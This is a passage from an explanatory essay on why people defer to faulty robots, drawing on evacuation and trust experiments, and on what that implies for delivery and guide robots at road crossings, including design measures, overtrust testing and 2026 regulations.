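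Each person spent about two and a half hours with the robot, which a hidden operator ran from a fixed script, according to *הבעות פנים ברובוטים* on the Israeli news site סרוגים. The robot made no errors in the first two sessions. In the third, it gave irrelevant answers, interrupted, reasoned badly and kept asking people to repeat themselves. The expressive robot's influence on people's decisions then fell by more than half.

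Ayaz and colleagues write that errors damaged trust and reduced influence whether or not the robot was expressive. But when the expressive robot erred, activity rose in brain regions that people use to detect broken expectations and to work out others' intentions, and levels of the hormone oxytocin rose too. The higher a person's oxytocin, the less she trusted the robot and the less often she took its advice. People seem to have taken an interruption as rudeness when the robot was lively and as a fault when it was motionless. Frank Krueger, one of the researchers, concludes that errors harm a charming robot more than a plain one, though the evidence for this is less clear than his conclusion suggests.

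The order of the sessions is also a problem. If the errors always came in the third session, boredom or fatigue after two hours with a machine could explain some of the fall. Elson and colleagues found that conformity to robots fell in the second half of a much simpler experiment. Comparison with a group whose robot made no errors in the third session would show how much of the fall came from the errors. DT Next's *New brain study* adds that all the participants were young men who met only one model of robot.

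The Merced results need not conflict with the Pepper results. The Merced figures do not include a group whose robot made no mistakes, so they cannot show that errors had no effect. The 59 percent could have been 80 percent if the robot had never lost its way. Both robots erred in front of people and had human-like features that people responded to, but the Merced robot still led most people towards gunfire or flames, while Pepper could no longer persuade people in an argument.

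### Why people followed faulty robots in emergencies

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) lists the robot's performance, the risk and the evacuee's motivation as factors that may influence the decision to follow. But people have less time to decide in a fire than in a conversation, and someone with only seconds to choose may not stop to think about a robot's record. *Behavioral and Perceptual Responses to 3D Character and Volumetric Avatars* (de Souza Cardoso, Schleising and colleagues, 2026), a study of virtual characters in a setting with conflicting guidance, suggests that people may comply because they have to settle quickly on something, without any lasting trust in the character. If so, a questionnaire about trust would predict very little about what people do in a fire.

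*In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that people in simulations without a realistic emergency did not trust a robot that had already made mistakes. This gives some support to the idea that time pressure leads people to follow a faulty robot, but a realistic emergency also adds fear and noise, and the Georgia Tech researchers suggest that it turned their robot into an authority figure. To isolate time pressure, researchers would have to keep the fire and the robot the same and change only how fast the smoke arrived.

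Seeing nothing better to do cannot fully explain why people follow a bad guide. The volunteers at Georgia Tech walked away from a marked exit, and the students at Merced passed safe exits or hiding places. When the Merced robot lost power, everyone found safety without help. Since people had alternatives they could use, the robot must have distracted them, or they must have given it more weight than what they saw.

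The kind of error probably matters more than the number of errors. Pepper was asking people to accept its reasoning, and its illogical suggestions were failures of that reasoning. Losing the way to a conference room is a weaker reason to doubt a robot's knowledge of fire exits. Pepper also kept making errors for a whole session, whereas the Merced robot made two and admitted both, which may have made it seem honest. Ayaz and colleagues have yet to test whether an admission or an apology wins back trust in Pepper.

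A robot that fails is also different from one that has other priorities. *red or blue door exploring the behavioural consequences of trust* distinguishes between trust lost because of a robot's error and trust lost because of its choice, and describes a virtual maze for comparing the two. If a delivery robot crosses a road through a narrow gap in traffic, its sensors may have misjudged the gap, or its makers may have accepted a level of risk for a food order that nobody would accept for themselves. In the second case, the robot has made no error by its own standard, but its crossing is still a bad guide for a pedestrian.

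People sometimes discount a robot's cue when it makes no sense. In a second experiment by Perez-Osorio and colleagues, 39 people heard a request such as "something to drink" and then saw iCub look at a bottle of juice or a bottle of fabric softener. A letter then appeared beneath one of the bottles. People responded faster when the letter was beneath the bottle iCub had looked at, but only if that bottle suited the request. They discounted a senseless glance within about a second in a calm laboratory, while some people at Georgia Tech stood beside a robot that was pointing into a blocked room. The laboratory task measured a shift of attention, not a decision, but the contrast suggests that fear or the robot's role as a guide made people less likely to discount a senseless cue.

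Demand effects, which occur when participants do what they think the experiment requires, are hard to exclude in any of the evacuations. The Georgia Tech researchers asked people at the start of the session to follow the robot, and had not withdrawn that instruction when the alarm went off. According to the Christian Science Monitor, the researchers themselves suggested that people may also have known they were in no real danger, followed out of politeness, or trusted technology more because they were young.

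The Merced students may have been playing along, even though they all escaped once the robot lost power. A student who treated the session as a game would also follow the robot while it worked and look for an exit when it stopped. A better check would be for the experimenter to say beforehand, truthfully, that following the robot is optional and that some people do and some don't. If far fewer students then followed it into the fire, much of the 59 percent would have been obedience to the experimenter.

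### Which of these conditions hold at a crossing

A person at a kerb is in some of the same circumstances as the evacuee. The number they share depends on whether the person has met the robot by chance or is holding its handle.

| Condition | Simulated evacuation | Sighted bystander beside a delivery robot | Blind handler with a guide robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little time to decide | Yes | Seldom at the kerb, often in the road | Seldom at the kerb, often in the road |
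| Safe alternative | A marked exit or a hiding place | Staying on the pavement | Staying on the pavement |
| Reason to think she should follow | The experimenters or the robot asked her to | None, unless the robot asks | She has chosen it as her guide |
| Chance to see the robot's errors | Minutes before | A few seconds, if at all | Months of use, but many errors are hard to hear |

Most of what made people follow faulty robots does not apply to a bystander. She can wait safely because she is not escaping a fire, and nobody has appointed the robot as her guide. The figures of 59 percent and 26 out of 26 therefore probably greatly overestimate how many pedestrians would follow a delivery robot into traffic against their own judgement. A pedestrian who is late for a bus is a little more like the evacuee, and time pressure did make players of the virtual pizza game more likely to cross.

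The evacuation results are a better warning about guide robots. A handler has agreed to be led, depends on the robot for the rest of her journey, and may like it after months together. If liking a robot makes people more likely to follow it in traffic, as it seems to in a virtual fire, she could become more willing to accept a doubtful "go" even though the robot is no better at crossing roads. Once they are in the road, she is also short of time, like an evacuee. No experiment has tested this with blind handlers.

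Both of them differ from the people who sorted cubes with iCub, because on a road they rarely find out who was right. Suppose a robot steps out at a bad moment once in 1,000 crossings, and in nine out of ten of those cases the driver slows down so smoothly that nobody notices. A commuter who crosses beside it twice every day will notice a mistake about once in 14 years, and until the first one the robot will seem perfectly reliable.

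Needless waiting is much easier to see. The cautious robot in the earlier example often stood still when it was safe to cross, and anyone beside it could tell that it was wrong. Experience would then teach people to ignore the robot's "wait" and trust its "go", even though a wrong "go" is more dangerous. A blind handler would feel each unnecessary stop through the handle, but she might never learn that a car had braked for her.

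## Designing and regulating robots that people may follow

Pedestrians who rarely find out when a robot was wrong cannot learn by themselves how much to trust it. Most of the responsibility therefore falls on the companies that design and test robots, and on the authorities that allow them onto roads and pavements. Researchers and standards bodies have suggested several ways to make deferring to robots less dangerous. There is a plausible reason to expect most of them to work, but little evidence from real crossings.

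### Reporting a stop instead of telling people to cross

As early as 2018, *Road Vehicles*, a technical report for designers from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), did not recommend that automated vehicles use external displays to tell pedestrians when to cross. Such instructions could be wrong or fail to account for other vehicles nearby. Israel and Sweden ran campaigns to stop human drivers from telling pedestrians when to cross, because drivers had waved schoolchildren across without realising that other cars were speeding through the next lane.

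A display can instead show what the vehicle itself is going to do, such as "intend to yield". ISO expects the vehicle to report its intention more reliably than a human driver would, because its software has already planned the action.

This approach disadvantages the people who most need help. A child or someone with poor sight may struggle to check the other lane, and a blind pedestrian gets no information from a light. ISO's report nevertheless recommends visual signals, because extra sounds could conflict with the warning noise that American rules require from quiet electric cars.

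People may still treat a robot's report as advice, whatever its wording, but designers can at least avoid messages that seem to address one person. In an example from ISO's report, a vehicle signals that it has recognised a pedestrian, and a nearby motorcyclist acts on the signal although the vehicle has not detected him. "Stopping" is safer than "I see you" because it is true for everyone who can read it.

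### Crossing lawfully when nobody seems to be watching

The simplest rule for a delivery robot is to obey the crossing signal every time, even when the road is clear and its customer is several streets away. Crossing on red could save time, but anyone at the kerb might copy the robot, including people its sensors have missed.

This rule is based mainly on what people in the Korean video study said they would do, and nobody has tested it at a real crossing. A blatant violation might even put people off. *Peek into the 'White-Box'* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a video from September 2022 in which a delivery robot hesitated at a crime scene and then drove through the police tape. The incident confused onlookers and raised public concern about the robots' reliability.

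The cost is easy to estimate. If a light is red for R seconds in every cycle of C seconds, a robot that arrives at a random moment and always waits for green loses on average

R² / (2C)

seconds. With 60 seconds of red in a 90-second cycle, that is 20 seconds, so a delivery with six such crossings takes two minutes longer. This hardly matters to one customer, but a fleet that makes 1,000 such deliveries a day loses about 33 hours of robot time.

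A robot can cross a road lawfully and still be unsafe to follow. On a road 12 metres wide, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second needs 8 seconds to cross, while an older person walking at 0.8 metres per second needs 15. If they set off together with 10 seconds of green left, the older person will still have 4 metres to go when the lights change. Operators could program robots to start only when a slow walker would also have time to cross, but the robots would then spend more time waiting.

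### Showing uncertainty

A robot that shows when it is unsure lets people rely on it selectively. Suppose it chooses correctly at 99 percent of crossings and flags a tenth of its choices as doubtful, and 92 percent of the flagged choices are right. The unflagged choices must then be right about 99.8 percent of the time, so the odds that the robot is right are about 450 to 1 without a flag and less than 12 to 1 with one. A pedestrian who knew only the average would assume 99 to 1 every time. The benefit depends on how well the software predicts its own errors, because random flags would not help her judge when to rely on the robot. Even 450 to 1 is far too low for the robot's "go" to override a careful pedestrian's "wait" in the earlier example.

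On a university campus in Sydney, Yu and colleagues tested how bystanders respond to a robot's uncertainty. They built a white box on wheels that resembled a delivery robot and had it stop in front of a puddle with leaves in it. Its two lenses then flipped open. Anyone who bent down to look through them saw a picture of the path with the doubtful area coloured in, a description of the problem and a request for help, which they could answer aloud. Two hidden researchers controlled the robot's movements and replies.

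In 15.5 hours, people stepped in to help the robot 29 times, alone or in groups. Based on the researchers' estimates of foot traffic, about 13,000 people passed, so there was roughly one intervention for every 450 people. A waving flagpole did not attract significantly more attention. A two-note beep made more people glance at the robot, but few of them did more than glance. Of the 21 people interviewed who had noticed the robot and walked on, nine had not realised that it needed help. Three thought the beep was a warning not to bump into it. If people miss or misread a robot's message that it is uncertain, the message cannot help them judge how much to trust the robot.

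Ten of the helpers said the encounter had increased their trust in the robot, six said it had made no significant difference, and one said it had reduced their trust. Yu and colleagues suggest that admitting uncertainty made the robot seem intelligent, and that people liked having some control over it. They present this as good news for public acceptance.

This is closer to bad news for calibration. The robot had just failed to recognise a harmless puddle that most people could identify easily, which should not have raised anyone's estimate of its competence. Some participants thought their answers would teach it to handle the next puddle by itself, but a person was driving it, so their trust rested partly on an ability the robot did not have. The ten also came from a small group who had chosen to help and risked nothing if the robot was wrong.

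Yu and colleagues acknowledge that robots which ask for help may exploit the public's free labour, and that passers-by may give unreliable answers. Unreliable answers become a serious problem at a road. Most helpers just told the robot that it could go, and a passer-by who wrongly said this at a kerb could send the robot into traffic, along with anyone following it. An unsure robot would do better to stay on the pavement, ask a remote operator, and show people that it is waiting because it is unsure.

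### Keeping human-like cues within the robot's abilities

Eyes that turn towards a pedestrian suggest that the robot has noticed her. If they move on a timer, she may step in front of a robot that has not detected her. Designers can avoid this by tying each cue to the ability it implies. The eyes would turn only towards someone the sensors are tracking, and turn away if the sensors lose her. A robot that cannot understand speech would not greet people in a way that invites a reply.

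It is uncertain how much this would reduce deference. A gesturing humanoid led more people towards danger in the virtual fire than a plainer machine, but a human shape made little difference in the drone task. Glawe, Schmeckel and colleagues (2026) found similarly mixed results in a review of 22 studies of how robots affect people's autonomy and sense of agency. Human-likeness was one of five groups of factors that might matter, and the direction of the effects varied between settings such as education, care and delivery.

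Removing human-like features could also make a robot less appealing. One of Yu's participants compared looking through the lenses to meeting a puppy, and thought this encouraged people to care about the robot. Operators have reason to want that reaction, because robots that get stuck in snow may need help from passers-by.

But people read a good deal into the campus robot even though it had no face. Two passers-by took its waving flag for a greeting, and one participant credited it with "independent thinking". Removing the eyes from a delivery robot may therefore achieve little. Before adding or removing a feature, designers should ask people what they think the feature means and check whether the robot can do what they describe.

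### Making a stop easy to see and understand

A vehicle that brakes early and gently gives people more time to see what it is doing. From 50 kilometres per hour, a car that slows by 2 metres per second every second takes about 7 seconds and 48 metres to stop. Braking at twice that rate halves both the time and the distance. ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025), a newer guide to displays, uses the term "kinematic gesture" for a change of speed that lets others understand what a vehicle is about to do. Toyota, whose safety researchers contributed to the guide, points out that communicating through movement could make some additional hardware unnecessary.

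Early braking lengthens journeys, and designers may want vehicles to brake sharply instead to make the stop more obvious. ISO's newer guide warns that using a sharp stop as a signal may cause a rear-end collision and can make passengers uncomfortable or sick.

A stopped vehicle also has to show that it will stay stopped. Brown and colleagues first described the halting problem in videos of self-driving cars in real traffic. Some cars appeared to be waiting for another driver, then moved off just as that driver did. A pedestrian in that driver's place could already be in front of the car. The vehicle should therefore stay still until she has cleared its path, even if she hesitates, and give a warning before it starts. On a busy street this could delay it for a long time.

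The more clearly a car stops for a pedestrian, the more tempted she may be to walk past it into a lane that it hides from her. Stopping further back can help. By similar triangles, the length of the next lane that she can see past the car's front corner is proportional to the car's distance from her path, so stopping 6 metres away instead of 2 triples it. In the shuttle trials in Chemnitz, the stopping position affected how people rated the encounter, but a good rating does not mean that they looked for a second car.

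### Testing for overtrust before deployment

A company that wants to know whether people will follow its robot into danger has to run some trials in which the robot is wrong. It can run these in a simulator or on a closed road and ask each participant to state her own choice first, as in the experiments proposed earlier.

Suppose that, for each of two robots, testers collect 100 trials in which the participant wanted to wait and the robot set off. In 80 of each robot's trials the road was clear, so the robot was right. In the other 20 a car was coming.

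| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Followed when the robot was right | 59 of 80 (74 percent) | 48 of 80 (60 percent) |
| Followed when the robot was wrong | 1 of 20 (5 percent) | 12 of 20 (60 percent) |
| Followed overall | 60 of 100 | 60 of 100 |

In the test, participants who had correctly decided to wait abandoned that decision once with robot A and 12 times with robot B. A report that gave only the overall rate would hide this difference and make the robots look equally safe. If each robot set off wrongly beside a hesitant pedestrian once in 10,000 crossings on real streets, and people behaved as they did in the test, robot A would draw someone into danger 5 times in a million crossings and robot B 60 times.

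The two rates can be equal for different reasons. Robot B may move so confidently that people stop looking at the road, and a redesign could help with that. Or the participants may have no way to tell a good choice from a bad one, like a blind handler at a crossing where she can't hear the cars. Changing how the robot looks will not help her, so the robot's error rate has to be low enough to keep her safe.

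A robot that is wrong in a fifth of trials will also teach participants to distrust it, and the test will then underestimate how often people follow a robot that nearly always gets it right. It would be better to show a long run of correct choices before the first error, as the Leeds experiment did with its light. Each person can then provide only one first error, which makes the test expensive. If n people face such an error and none of them follows, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below roughly

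3 / n

A test would need about 60 people to rule out a rate above 5 percent, and about 300 to rule out a rate above 1 percent. The result would apply only to people like those tested, so a sample of students would provide little evidence about children or older pedestrians.

Testers need a comparison group without a robot, and should tell all participants that following the robot is optional. They should run separate trials in which the robot wrongly tells people to wait, because someone who stays on the pavement needlessly loses only time.

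### What the rules require in late 2026

None of the main international rules was written for situations in which people follow a robot's judgement, and the rules vary widely in how well they protect bystanders. In its 2025 guide to displays for people outside the vehicle, ISO recommends that designers consider children, older people and people with disabilities. However, the guide is voluntary and covers only driverless cars, lorries and buses, not pavement robots.

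Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a United Nations forum adopted binding rules for driverless vehicles on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must run a safety management system and present a safety case, a documented argument that the vehicle is safe enough. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises one of the two texts adopted, which requires virtual, track and real-world testing, and monitoring after deployment. The track tests would be suitable for trials with deliberate errors.

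These rules protect bystanders by making the vehicle drive safely. According to *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, a statement from the FIA, the international motoring federation, manufacturers must also give users clear guidance on how the system works and what its limits are. Pedestrians are not users, so this guidance will not reach them.

Delivery robots fall outside the new system. The vehicle categories in the other text cover cars, buses, lorries and small four-wheeled motor vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). The expert groups that reviewed existing vehicle regulations concluded that delivery robots and urban shuttles might need their own categories in future (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In June 2026 the groups were still working on marker lamps for automated vehicles.

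The main international safety standard for service robots is ISO 13482. Its revision, ISO's *Robotics*, was still an unpublished final draft in mid-2026. It sets safety requirements for physical contact between people and robots, which matter to bystanders a robot might hit and handlers it might pull. But limits on a robot's contact force don't protect a pedestrian who follows a delivery robot into the road from being hit by a car.

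The European Union's Machinery Regulation has the same weakness. It applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, and the Serbian standards institute ISS lists it among the laws related to the revised ISO 13482. The regulation protects every "exposed person", meaning anyone in a machine's danger zone, so it covers bystanders as well as operators. However, it only requires certain autonomous machines to tell operators what they are about to do and why. It is also doubtful whether a machine's danger zone includes the path of somebody else's lorry.

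Only the EU's AI Act explicitly addresses overtrust, under the term "automation bias". Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on the output. This could help a remote operator who has to approve a robot's crossing, but not a pedestrian at the kerb, who doesn't oversee the robot. Glawe and colleagues write that the Act requires developers to attend to human autonomy but offers limited guidance on which designs support it.

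The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amending law had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others. Even then, not every pavement robot will count as high-risk.

Section 316.2071 of the Florida Statutes gives delivery robots on pavements and crossings the duties of a pedestrian. They must obey traffic and pedestrian signals, yield to pedestrians and avoid unreasonably interfering with them. The law was presumably meant to prevent collisions and obstruction, but it also means that people who copy a compliant robot are copying lawful behaviour.

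Cheon and Shin report that in July 2023 South Korea's transport ministry exempted delivery robots from road traffic regulations for two years, to help companies develop and sell them. In the busier of the two Seoul districts they studied, an employee of the robot company watched the robots from a distance. An employee can stop a robot that sets off at the wrong moment, but may be too far away to stop a commuter who has followed it.

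### Incidents at crossings in 2025 and 2026

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American federal road safety regulator, has opened investigations into incidents in which Waymo's driverless taxis endangered children on foot. In Atlanta in September 2025, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus that was letting children off, then drove round the bus and past its extended stop arm. Waymo recalled its software that December, after the investigation opened. On 23 January 2026, another Waymo car struck a child near a primary school in Santa Monica. The child had run into the road from behind a double-parked car and suffered minor injuries.

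Both cases are evidence about how driverless cars behave near children, but they should not be counted as deference, because neither account describes a child who acted on the car's choice. In Santa Monica the child ran out from behind another vehicle, which suggests a blocked view. In Atlanta the danger was that children might have relied on the car to stay put once it had stopped, but the regulator's description does not mention anyone who did.

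Investigators could rarely tell from the robot's records alone whether a pedestrian had deferred to it, because the records do not show what the pedestrian had already decided. They would have to interview the pedestrian soon afterwards. They would also need video from before the robot moved, because a pedestrian who had already stepped off the kerb was not following the robot.
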